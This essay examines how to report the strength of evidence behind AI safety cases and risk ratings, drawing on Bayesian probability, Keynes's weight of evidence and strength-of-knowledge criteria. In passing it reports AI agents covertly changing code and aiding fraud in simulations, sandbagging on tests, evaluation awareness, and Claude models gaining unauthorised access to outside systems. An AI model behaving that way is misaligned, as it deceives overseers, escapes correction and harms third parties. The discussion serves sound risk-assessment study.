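# Expressing how strong the evidence is behind AI safety cases and risk estimates

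## Why a low risk number can rest on weak evidence

A risk estimate gives the likelihood of some harm, but not the quality of the evidence behind it. Analysts in several fields have built methods for reporting that quality beside the number, including strength-of-knowledge ratings, from risk science, and NUSAP, a notation from environmental assessment. Both may be useful for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because developers now publish judgements that the risk of catastrophe is "low" or "very low".

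Suppose a valve and a new piece of control software each have a reported 1% chance of serious failure per use. Engineers ran the valve 3,000 times under working conditions, and it failed 30 times. Nobody has yet run the software in real use, and its 1% is the figure five experts agreed on after discussing it for an hour.

A plant manager who sees only a 1% failure rate for both the valve and the software will treat the two alike. With 30 failures in 3,000 runs, the valve's true failure rate probably lies between about 0.7% and 1.4%, so if the plant can tolerate 2%, the valve easily passes. The manager has no comparable evidence that the software does. The manager also can't see how much each estimate would change with new data. If each system ran ten more times and failed once, the valve's record would become 31 failures in 3,010 runs, or 1.03%. The software's new estimate would depend on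 how many trials the experts' discussion counts as. If it counts as ten (a tenth of a failure in ten runs, which is 1%), the estimate would become 1.1 failures in 20 runs, or 5.5%. Another hundred trials would therefore barely change the valve's estimate, but could reverse the decision to install the software.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. They warn of "paper safety", where the document approves a conclusion without scrutinizing it. They also object that AI safety cases tend to argue from the absence of problems in late testing. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly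 because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes haven't crashed.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, usually ending with a rating in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report covers how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do and tend to do, the protections in place, and the remaining risk.

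One of the risks in these reports is misalignment, a model's tendency to act on aims that its developers and users did not intend. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Like the plant manager, a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell how strong the evidence behind it is.

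### From a broad claim to a test score

No single test can settle a claim as broad as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer can break such a claim into pieces narrow enough to check against evidence. They mostly use two methods. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and assumes that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with one about something testable, and assumes that the testable thing is a fair proxy. A simplified version of their argument follows.

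| Claim | Assumption that links it to the claim above |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | (top claim) |
| The model does not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks | Conventional and novel attacks cover the field, and monitoring will catch the novel ones in time |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer has examined the easiest routes to harm |
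| It cannot reach an apprentice's score on a set of hacking puzzles | The puzzles and the pass mark reflect real conditions |
| It scored below that mark in this test | The testers drew out the model's full ability |

The safety case can fail at any entry in the right-hand column, even if the test result at the bottom is sound. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for some of their assumptions, including the assumption that they have found every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability.

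They make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), explain the idea with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant, the diamond is safe wherever it is. If the robber is able-bodied, one has to show that the robber is in jail (a control argument) or does not steal (a trustworthiness argument). The early sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses an inability argument. This is the simplest kind of argument, but it stops working as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues rate its usefulness for very powerful systems as weak.

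The evidence for an inability argument comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform particular dangerous tasks. Evaluators don't want to test directly whether a model can help terrorists make a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as basic questions about bioweapon development. Proxy validity is how well a test measures the real-world capability or tendency it stands for. For an inability argument, the most important requirement is that a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the real one.

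A low score can also come from poor testing. Evaluators may prompt a model clumsily, or fail to give it the tools that a real attacker would. The model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the model further on human demonstrations of the task to see whether the hidden ability appears. They concede that this can fail, for instance if there are too few demonstrations or an advanced model resists the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called sandbagging hypothetical. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes a separate claim about containing the harm from it.

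In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in a safety case. "The model might be dangerous after all" is too vague to qualify. One defeater that an outsider can check, from the template by Goemans and colleagues, is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks at which the model does badly.

### Probability and the knowledge behind it

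In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, the risk scientist Aven (2019) proposes writing a probability as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K, to keep both the estimate and its basis in view. K is everything the assessor relied on: data, models, assumptions and expert judgements. A probability of 1% then means that the assessor is as unsure about A as about drawing the one red ball from an urn of 100 balls. The estimates for the valve and the software have the same probability and differ only in K.

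No assessor can escape the K. As *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)* (2016) stresses, a probability is always relative to some state of knowledge, so two people can reasonably attach different numbers to the same event. The trouble starts when a number travels without its K, and particularly when K contains a doubtful assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of serious misuse of a model is 0.1% if the proxy tasks are valid and 20% if they are not, and that there is one chance in ten that they are not. Then

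P(A) = (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0209,

or about 2.1%. An assessor who takes validity for granted and reports 0.1% has made no arithmetical mistake, yet has left out nearly all of the risk. With firm figures for the doubtful assumption, the assessor could simply report 2.1%. Often nobody has firm figures, and risk analysts dispute whether a probability can still express the state of the evidence by itself. Aven thinks not. On his account a food is safe only if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough.

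It helps to distinguish four things. The chance of harm is the estimate itself, 1% for both the valve and the software. The spread is the range around that estimate, such as 0.7% to 1.4%. Confidence in the argument is the degree of belief that its reasoning supports its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times in 20. The 95% describes the forecasting process and is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast is itself a probability. The fourth is the quality of the background knowledge in K.

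A risk estimate can be low and precise even when the evidence behind it is weak. Five experts who all trained in the same school may give estimates between 0.9% and 1.1% even if they know very little about the risk. Ten thousand runs of a hacking test can fix a model's score to a fraction of a percentage point, but if the test has little to do with real attacks, an argument from that score to safety deserves little confidence. A developer can also replace a strong claim with a weaker one that has better support. Barrett and colleagues contrast a flat claim of no cyber risk, which is hard to support, with the weaker claim that harm above some stated size has at most some stated probability, which may deserve more confidence.

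### Three faults in the evidence

Evidence can be poor in different ways, and a rating is more useful if it shows which way, because the remedies differ.

Background knowledge is weak when data exist but nobody understands well what they mean. For example, AI developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether the models just learned in training to game these benchmarks. More scores of the same kind would not help much without an understanding of how scores relate to behaviour when the stakes are real.

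A low risk estimate can rest on a contested assumption, a premise that informed people disagree about and the available evidence does not settle. For example, some inability arguments judge a model's danger by comparing it with a capable human. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a defeater for one such argument: an AI system may use strategies that no human would, in which case the comparison understates the risk. Its authors know of no alternative threshold and leave the doubt open for that branch of the case. Such disagreements are common in the field. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes among them whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures that control them. An assessor who cannot resolve such a dispute can at least give the estimate under each view, since a single figure would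 hide the disagreement.

A risk number can be low because evidence is missing, which is perhaps the hardest fault to notice from inside an assessment. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found that set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but readers who saw only the July count could not have known that transcripts were missing.

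### Why AI assessments are prone to all three

Safety engineers in older industries can often estimate risk by counting accidents. AI has few catastrophes to count, and it takes a long record to show that something is rare. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit on the chance that a system causes a catastrophe during one deployment period. A developer would need about 3,000 comparable, independent deployment periods without a catastrophe to show from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below that limit. No developer has a record close to that long, so the estimate has to come from models, tests and judgement. Goemans and colleagues declined to use a numerical risk threshold because they thought it would suggest rigour that the methods lack.

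Evidence about one model may also not apply to its successor. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Sometimes evaluators cannot get a measurement at all. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, according to *the perilous state of frontier ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

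Tests can be a poorer guide to real use for AI models than for other engineered products. Unlike a valve, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes. This possibility makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use, and repeating the test does not solve the problem.

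Finally, developers largely assess their own products. Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Its policy automatically requires full outside review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers examine their own systems, and recommend that outsiders look for defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail.

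Outside reviewers can reach different conclusions from the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from its models automating research as very low, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support that rating. Reviewers can also depend on the developer for information and permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

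## Can a probability already express the strength of its evidence?

Many statisticians would call a separate rating of the evidence redundant. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief given everything that person knows, so it already takes thin evidence into account. A fixed rule determines how the probability should change when more evidence arrives. If a rating of "weak" appeared beside the probability, a reader might count the same doubt twice.

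Bayesians often explain degrees of belief through bets. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1% will pay up to one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and will also sell the ticket at that price. A person's prices are coherent if no bookmaker can combine bets at those prices into a certain loss for that person, which requires the prices to follow the rules of probability.

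In "Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly", O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. The difficulty, in their view, is eliciting it, which means questioning experts to find out what probabilities they hold. Experts usually give only a few figures, such as a median and an upper limit, and many different distributions fit those. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) therefore treat the expert's distribution as itself uncertain.

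### Keynes and the weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the classic argument on the other side in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he separated the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A relevant new finding can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

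Keynes compared two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in some unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn.

He also insisted that weight differs from precision. He imagined a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely, and supposed that further evidence ruled out 6 and 7. This adds to the evidence but also increases the likely error, because more of the probability is now far from 5. A developer who runs a better set of tests may also end up with a wider range, and a reader should not count that against the tests.

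Keynes himself was unsure that weight had much practical significance, and he thought that one often could not say which of two bodies of evidence was larger. Later in the book he accepted that weight should influence close decisions, but he found no principle for calculating how much. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts how he returned to the subject in his *General Theory*, where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". Philosophers still do not agree on how to measure weight.

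In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues challenge the "probability is perfect" thesis from the perspective of engineering practice. They concede that a probability may be enough when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. Usually, though, experts assess the risk and managers or politicians decide. These decision-makers cannot tell from the probability alone whether K, the background knowledge behind it, is strong or weak. Flage and colleagues therefore want assessors to report both the probability and a description of K.

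A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. A manager who hears only a single probability, such as "1%", doesn't learn everything the engineers knew. But this doesn't show that the engineers need anything beyond probability to represent their own beliefs, so the natural Bayesian answer is for them to report more of their probabilities.

### Resilience and the full distribution

The earlier example of the valve and the control software, with new figures, illustrates what that would involve. The valve has now failed 100 times in 10,000 runs, and the experts' judgement about the software counts for as much as one failure in 100 runs. A Bayesian can describe each unknown failure rate with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Each failure adds one to a, and each successful run adds one to b.

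| | Software, Beta(1, 99) | Valve, Beta(100, 9900) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Central 95% range | 0.03% to 3.7% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Estimate after one more run, which fails | 1.98% | 1.01% |
| Estimate after 100 more runs without failure | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| Chance of five or more failures in the next 100 runs | about 3% | about 0.4% |

One failure raises the software's estimate from 1/100 to 2/101, or about 2%, but barely changes the valve's. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would move it only a little. Resilience seems to cover much of what Keynes meant by weight, and the distribution expresses it without any extra label.

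The difference also affects decisions. The chance of failure on a single run is 1% with either device. Over the next hundred runs, the plant should expect one failure with either device, but five or more failures are about eight times as likely with the software, because its true rate may be well above 1%. If the plant could cope with two failures but not five, its manager should prefer the valve, and can work that out from the distributions alone.

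Many people would prefer the valve even for a single run, and resilience cannot justify that preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that resilience distinguishes a well-tested coin from an untested one but gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin when both have a probability of one half of landing heads. A strict Bayesian has to regard that preference as a mistake, or as a sign that the person suspects a trick.

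A probability can also be resilient for a bad reason. In a talk quoted in *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities*, the philosopher Amanda Askell says that a belief about a coin can be resilient because of either evidence or a strong prior expectation. An assessor who feels sure of the software could write down Beta(100, 9900) without having watched a single run, and the curve would be identical to the valve's. A reader who has the full distribution still needs to know where the 100 and the 9,900 came from.

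### When the model itself may be wrong

The beta calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that the runs do not affect one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, in its account of the philosopher Isaac Levi, that every model of uncertain belief makes some assumptions. If all 10,000 valve runs took place in summer, they give a narrow range for summer but little evidence about frost, and the manager could not tell this from Beta(100, 9900).

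A Bayesian can expand the model to include conditions that might change the failure rate. Suppose the engineers see a 5% chance that the seals harden in frost, which would make the valve fail in 10% of winter runs. The winter estimate then becomes (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 10%), or 1.45%. But this works only if someone has thought of frost. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) use "ignorance" only for cases where assessors do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and cannot sensibly specify a distribution or even a range. Goemans and colleagues face a similar problem in their AI safety case, which assumes that the developer has examined the easiest routes to harm.

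Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for errors that nobody has identified. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument for safety is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives P(X|A), the probability if its reasoning holds. The reader wants P(X). The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

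The probability of two things together is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Hence

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. The reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The report's authors could refine their calculation until it gave one in a billion, and the total would still be one in 10,000. To bring it down they would need evidence that the argument is sound, or that its failure would do no harm.

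The correction matters mainly for very small risks. If the report had given 10%, the same doubts would have moved the total only to 9.9%. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites his remark as a case where the estimate is far smaller than the chance that it is mistaken. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that people who warn of AI disaster give probabilities that are far from tiny. The correction therefore matters less for their forecasts than for a developer's judgment that a risk is "very low".

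### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues start with retracted papers to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that range probably understates the rate of serious error, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

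They also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases. They think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One analysis for the RHIC, an American collider, took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in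 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

These rates may not carry over well to AI safety cases, which are newer than biomedical papers and often written by people with a stake in the answer. Ord and colleagues list such a stake as a source of bias. A count of how often outside reviewers find serious flaws in published AI safety arguments would be more relevant, but few such reviews exist yet.

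Ord and colleagues call P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, the most difficult part of the formula. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, where a disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming that it was.

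A rough starting point is the estimate a reader would have made before seeing the argument. But a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions like the RHIC's are harmless, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such collisions often destroyed planets. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. So most of the probability that an argument is flawed may come from flaws that leave its conclusion true.

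If the two extra numbers are guesses, the total is a guess too, but so is leaving out the second term, which amounts to setting it at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection to guesswork by noting that risk managers often have only rough expert probabilities and must use them when they cannot avoid a choice. Ord and colleagues also consider whether their own method might be wrong. In their example, the correction raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong, the estimate would still be about one in ten million.

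A second argument can shrink the correction if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the worked example falls from about 100 in a million to about two in a million. Two AI safety arguments that rely on the same capability tests would not be independent, because one bad test could undermine both.

A Bayesian can adopt all of this without departing from ordinary probability theory. But as Ord and colleagues admit, no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because estimating P(not A) requires a further argument that may also be flawed. Assessors have to stop somewhere, and whatever they assume at that point stays in K.

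### Intervals instead of single numbers

An assessor who cannot defend any single figure could report a range. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, explain that an interval probability of 5% to 30% means that the assessor, given K, is unwilling to be more exact, not that a true probability lies somewhere inside the interval. Ranges distinguish Keynes's two urns, because the assessor would report exactly 50% for the first and 0 to 100% for the second. In the earlier proxy-task example, an assessor with no idea whether the tasks were valid would put the chance of serious misuse at 0.1% to 20%.

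Such an interval can be wide because the evidence conflicts, even when there is more evidence than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about which way a coin is biased. This is a counterexample to treating the interval's width as a measure of weight, a version of which Peden (2018) defends in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*.

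Intervals can also behave oddly as evidence comes in. Someone who starts with an interval of 0 to 100% for a hypothesis may never narrow it, because that range includes opinions so close to certainty that ordinary evidence barely changes them. New evidence can even widen an interval. Suppose a friend paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes a claim on one side and its opposite on the other, putting the true one on heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50%. Once the coin lands, it is heads only if the claim showing is true, so a person who knows nothing about that claim now has an interval of 0 to 100% for heads. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, not just those that use intervals.

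A wide interval is hard to use in a decision. If a plant tolerates a 2% risk, an interval of 0.1% to 20% doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Judging by the upper end is cautious, but it would block almost anything new, including a replacement for something more dangerous. Judging by the midpoint turns the interval back into a single number.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses two bets, offered one after the other, to argue that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose a person's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Under many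 proposed rules both bets are optional, so the person may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

Chandler and others weakened this argument by showing that at least one rule for intervals forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. That rule leads to strange choices in other cases, and philosophers still disagree about which rule to use. Flage and colleagues raise a simpler objection, that a risk analyst who finds a single number arbitrary has to defend two numbers to give an interval. When background knowledge is poor, they recommend keeping the exact probability, describing the knowledge beside it, and adding an interval only where the information naturally takes that form. Subjective logic, a calculus that some researchers apply to safety cases, instead assigns a separate number to the uncommitted part of a belief.

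### What a rating can add for a committed Bayesian

Even someone who thinks probability is a perfect way to express uncertainty may want a rating of the evidence, as a short guide to distributions and sources that most readers will never see. Such a rating can show where more evidence would help. Suppose the plant will install a device only if its estimated failure rate is at most 2%, and it has time for 100 more test runs. It should use them on the software, because four or more failures would push the software over the limit, and the chance of that is about 6%. No result would push the valve over the limit. Even if the valve failed all 100 times, its estimated failure rate under the formula would be only 1.98%, although by then engineers should have stopped trusting the formula.

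Keynes could find no clear principle for when to stop gathering evidence. Later Bayesians have a partial one: continue as long as the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost. But that calculation needs a full probability distribution, which a developer who describes a risk only as "low" has not supplied. If the developer also rates the evidence as "weak", readers at least know that more evidence might change the answer. The rating is more useful if the developer explains why the evidence is weak. Strength-of-knowledge ratings are meant to provide that explanation by assessing assumptions, data, expert agreement and understanding. If the problem is scarce data, the developer should run more tests, but if it is the argument connecting the tests to real harm, the money would be better spent on an independent argument.

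A rating can also help a reader decide how far to trust an assessor. A Bayesian treats another person's probability as evidence, and its value depends on how that person arrived at it. Two evaluators who each report 1% after running their own tests should persuade a reader more than two who each report 1% after reading the same developer's results. The reader also needs to know whether the assessor would have reported a higher risk if the risk had been higher. If a developer's tests could not have detected deliberate underperformance, the developer would have reported low risk whether or not the model was deliberately underperforming, so the report should hardly change the reader's mind about whether it was.

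## Rating the strength of the knowledge behind a risk estimate

The usual criteria for rating strength of knowledge come from work on offshore oil and gas platforms. *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) describes an analyst who must estimate the chance that a gas leak in a platform's compressor module will ignite. That chance depends on how the gas spreads, which the analyst has only a crude model of. The analyst also assumes that an average number of workers will be nearby, although the real number varies widely. The report gives a probability of ignition and an expected number of deaths, but a manager cannot tell from these figures that the analyst used a crude model and assumed an average crew size.

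Flage and Aven call such weak points uncertainty factors. They treat the probability as the analyst's degree of belief given the background knowledge, K, so they don't regard the probability itself as uncertain. The uncertainty is about where the gas will go and how many people will be there. They therefore want analysts to list these factors and grade each one on how uncertain it is and how much it affects the result.

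### The four criteria

The first grade depends on four criteria. The table gives them in today's terms, "weak" and "strong" knowledge.

| Criterion | Weak if any one of these holds | Strong only if all of these hold |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Analysts understand the phenomena poorly, and have no models or only ones that seem to predict badly | Analysts understand the phenomena well, and their models have proved accurate enough |
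| Data | Reliable data do not exist | Reliable data are plentiful |
| Assumptions | The assumptions greatly simplify reality | The assumptions seem very reasonable |
| Expert agreement | Experts disagree | Experts broadly agree |

Anything in between is moderate, for example when analysts understand the phenomena well but have only simple models, or have some reliable data but not much. Flage and Aven offer these criteria as a guideline and leave the grade to the analyst's judgement.

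In the earlier example, the valve would probably rate as strong, because engineers understand it and have plenty of test data. The control software rates as weak even though its experts agreed, because a lack of data is enough on its own for a weak rating.

The second grade is for sensitivity. Sensitivity is significant if a fairly small change in an assumed value would alter the conclusion, for instance by pushing the risk over the company's limit. It is moderate if only a fairly large change would do so, and minor if the change would have to be unrealistically large. Suppose two databases give very different predictions of how many gas leaks a platform will have in a year. The calculated risk is roughly proportional to the number of leaks, so this factor scores high on both uncertainty and sensitivity. It deserves closer examination than an equally uncertain factor that hardly affects the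 result.

Flage and Aven also grade each factor's effect on vulnerability, which is the damage to expect once an accident has begun. If leaks are very rare, a crude model of the gas may make little difference to the total risk, but it could still greatly affect what the crew should expect after a leak.

### From "uncertainty" to "strength of knowledge"

The 2009 paper grades uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant, and does not use the term "strength of knowledge" for its ratings. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017) trace how the label changed in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*. In 2013 Aven used the same conditions to grade strength of knowledge, so that minor uncertainty became strong knowledge and significant uncertainty became weak knowledge. Flage and colleagues did the same in 2014, although another paper Aven co-wrote that year still graded uncertainty.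 The newer name fits the theory better. If a probability already expresses uncertainty about an event, a second grade called "uncertainty" is confusing, whereas "strength of knowledge" clearly refers to K.

The rule for combining the criteria also varied between papers. In a 2012 version, one good condition was enough for low uncertainty and one bad condition was enough for high uncertainty, so a case with plentiful data but disagreement among experts qualified as both. A 2015 paper that Goerlandt co-wrote required all four faults before uncertainty counted as high, a mistake for which Goerlandt and Reniers apologise. Under that rule, uncertainty would not count as high for an assessment with no data, no working model and simplistic assumptions, as long as the experts agreed.

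They also found an ambiguity in the original wording. If the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict badly, an assessor could call the uncertainty significant, because at least one condition for that grade holds, or moderate, because the case seems to lie between the extremes. Flage and Aven replied in 2017 with a clearer procedure, in which the assessor grades each of the four criteria separately and uses the lowest grade as the overall grade.

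### Should one weak criterion settle the grade?

Three possible grades on each of four criteria give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Only the all-strong combination is strong overall. Another 15 have no weak grade and are moderate, and the remaining 65 are weak. (The published table, which Goerlandt and Reniers reproduce, lists 16 moderate and 64 weak, which is off by one.) The rule is severe, although the combinations are not equally common in practice and a mature industry may have many all-strong cases.

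Goerlandt and Reniers think the rule is too severe. An estimate with good models, sound assumptions and agreeing experts but poor data gets the same grade as one that fails on everything, and they suspect that many analysts would call the first one strong. The rule can also penalise extra work. Aven added in 2014 that a criterion applies only where it is relevant. An analyst who uses no model can therefore skip the criterion on models and still be graded "strong", while one who has the same evidence and adds a crude model is graded "weak".

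In the rule's defence, high marks on three criteria often do not fix a fault in the fourth. For example, plentiful data and agreement among experts do not make a hacking test useful if it has little to do with real attacks. This defence works where an estimate needs both a sound model and good data, because a fault in either undermines it. But where the model and the data each support the conclusion separately, the better one can make up for the other. In their own 2016 scheme, Goerlandt and Reniers avoided the problem by reporting a separate grade for each kind of evidence. Separate grades are less convenient than a single word, but they let readers see what needs fixing.

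Expert agreement is the most doubtful of the four criteria, because experts can agree and be wrong. The rule gives some protection, since agreement cannot make knowledge strong unless the other three criteria are also met. Some later versions add a fifth criterion, the competence of the experts. Neither measure helps much if the same experts grade everything, because experts who share a misunderstanding of the phenomenon will probably give themselves good marks for understanding, assumptions and agreement. Grading by people outside the group would be safer. The agreement criterion can also make knowledge look weaker than it is, because Flage and Aven do not specify how many dissenters count as disagreement, or how well informed they must be.

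The grades are subjective too. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that assessors may differ over how much data is "much" and how reasonable is "very reasonable", just as people differ over what "probable" means. They also find that the assumptions criterion overlaps with the others, since models, data and expert judgements all contain assumptions. Flage and Aven never claimed that the grades were objective, and they regard the probability as a subjective judgement as well. The criteria still give critics specific claims to dispute, such as that reliable data are plentiful, which readers can check more easily than a bare "weak" or "strong".

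### Assumption deviation risk

A single grade for the whole of K does not show which assumption to worry about. Aven introduced assumption deviation risk in 2013 to deal with this. It is the risk that an assumption turns out wrong, judged by how likely that is, what the consequences would be, and how well the analyst knows both.

The analyst starts by listing the assumptions. In a study of a process plant, one might be that leaking gas ignites at once. The analyst then considers how reality could differ, such as the gas sometimes igniting 30 seconds late, and how likely that is. Khorsandi and Aven, who developed the method further in 2017, suggest asking what could cause the deviation, what drives those causes, whether the deviation has happened before, and what evidence suggests that it could happen.

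Next the analyst works out the effect on the result. Flage and colleagues write X for the number of deaths and T for the time to ignition in seconds, and compare the expected deaths in the two cases, E[X|T = 0] and E[X|T = 30]. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 0.5 and 3 deaths per leak, and that one leak in five ignites late. The expected number of deaths is then

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.0,

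which is double the figure that assumes immediate ignition. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would give the 0.5 and the 3, but not the chance of a late ignition.

The analyst then rates the knowledge behind these judgements as weak, moderate or strong. If it is weak or moderate, Aven allows the analyst to raise the assumption's risk score by one category. For example, if the "one in five" was little more than a guess, the analyst could raise an assumption from medium to high risk.

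Finally, the analyst decides which assumptions to investigate, starting with those with the highest scores. Sometimes the analyst can remove an assumption from K with a calculation like the one above, which averages over the ways the assumption might fail. Flage and colleagues note that this has limits, because any probability will still depend on the data and the current understanding of the phenomena.

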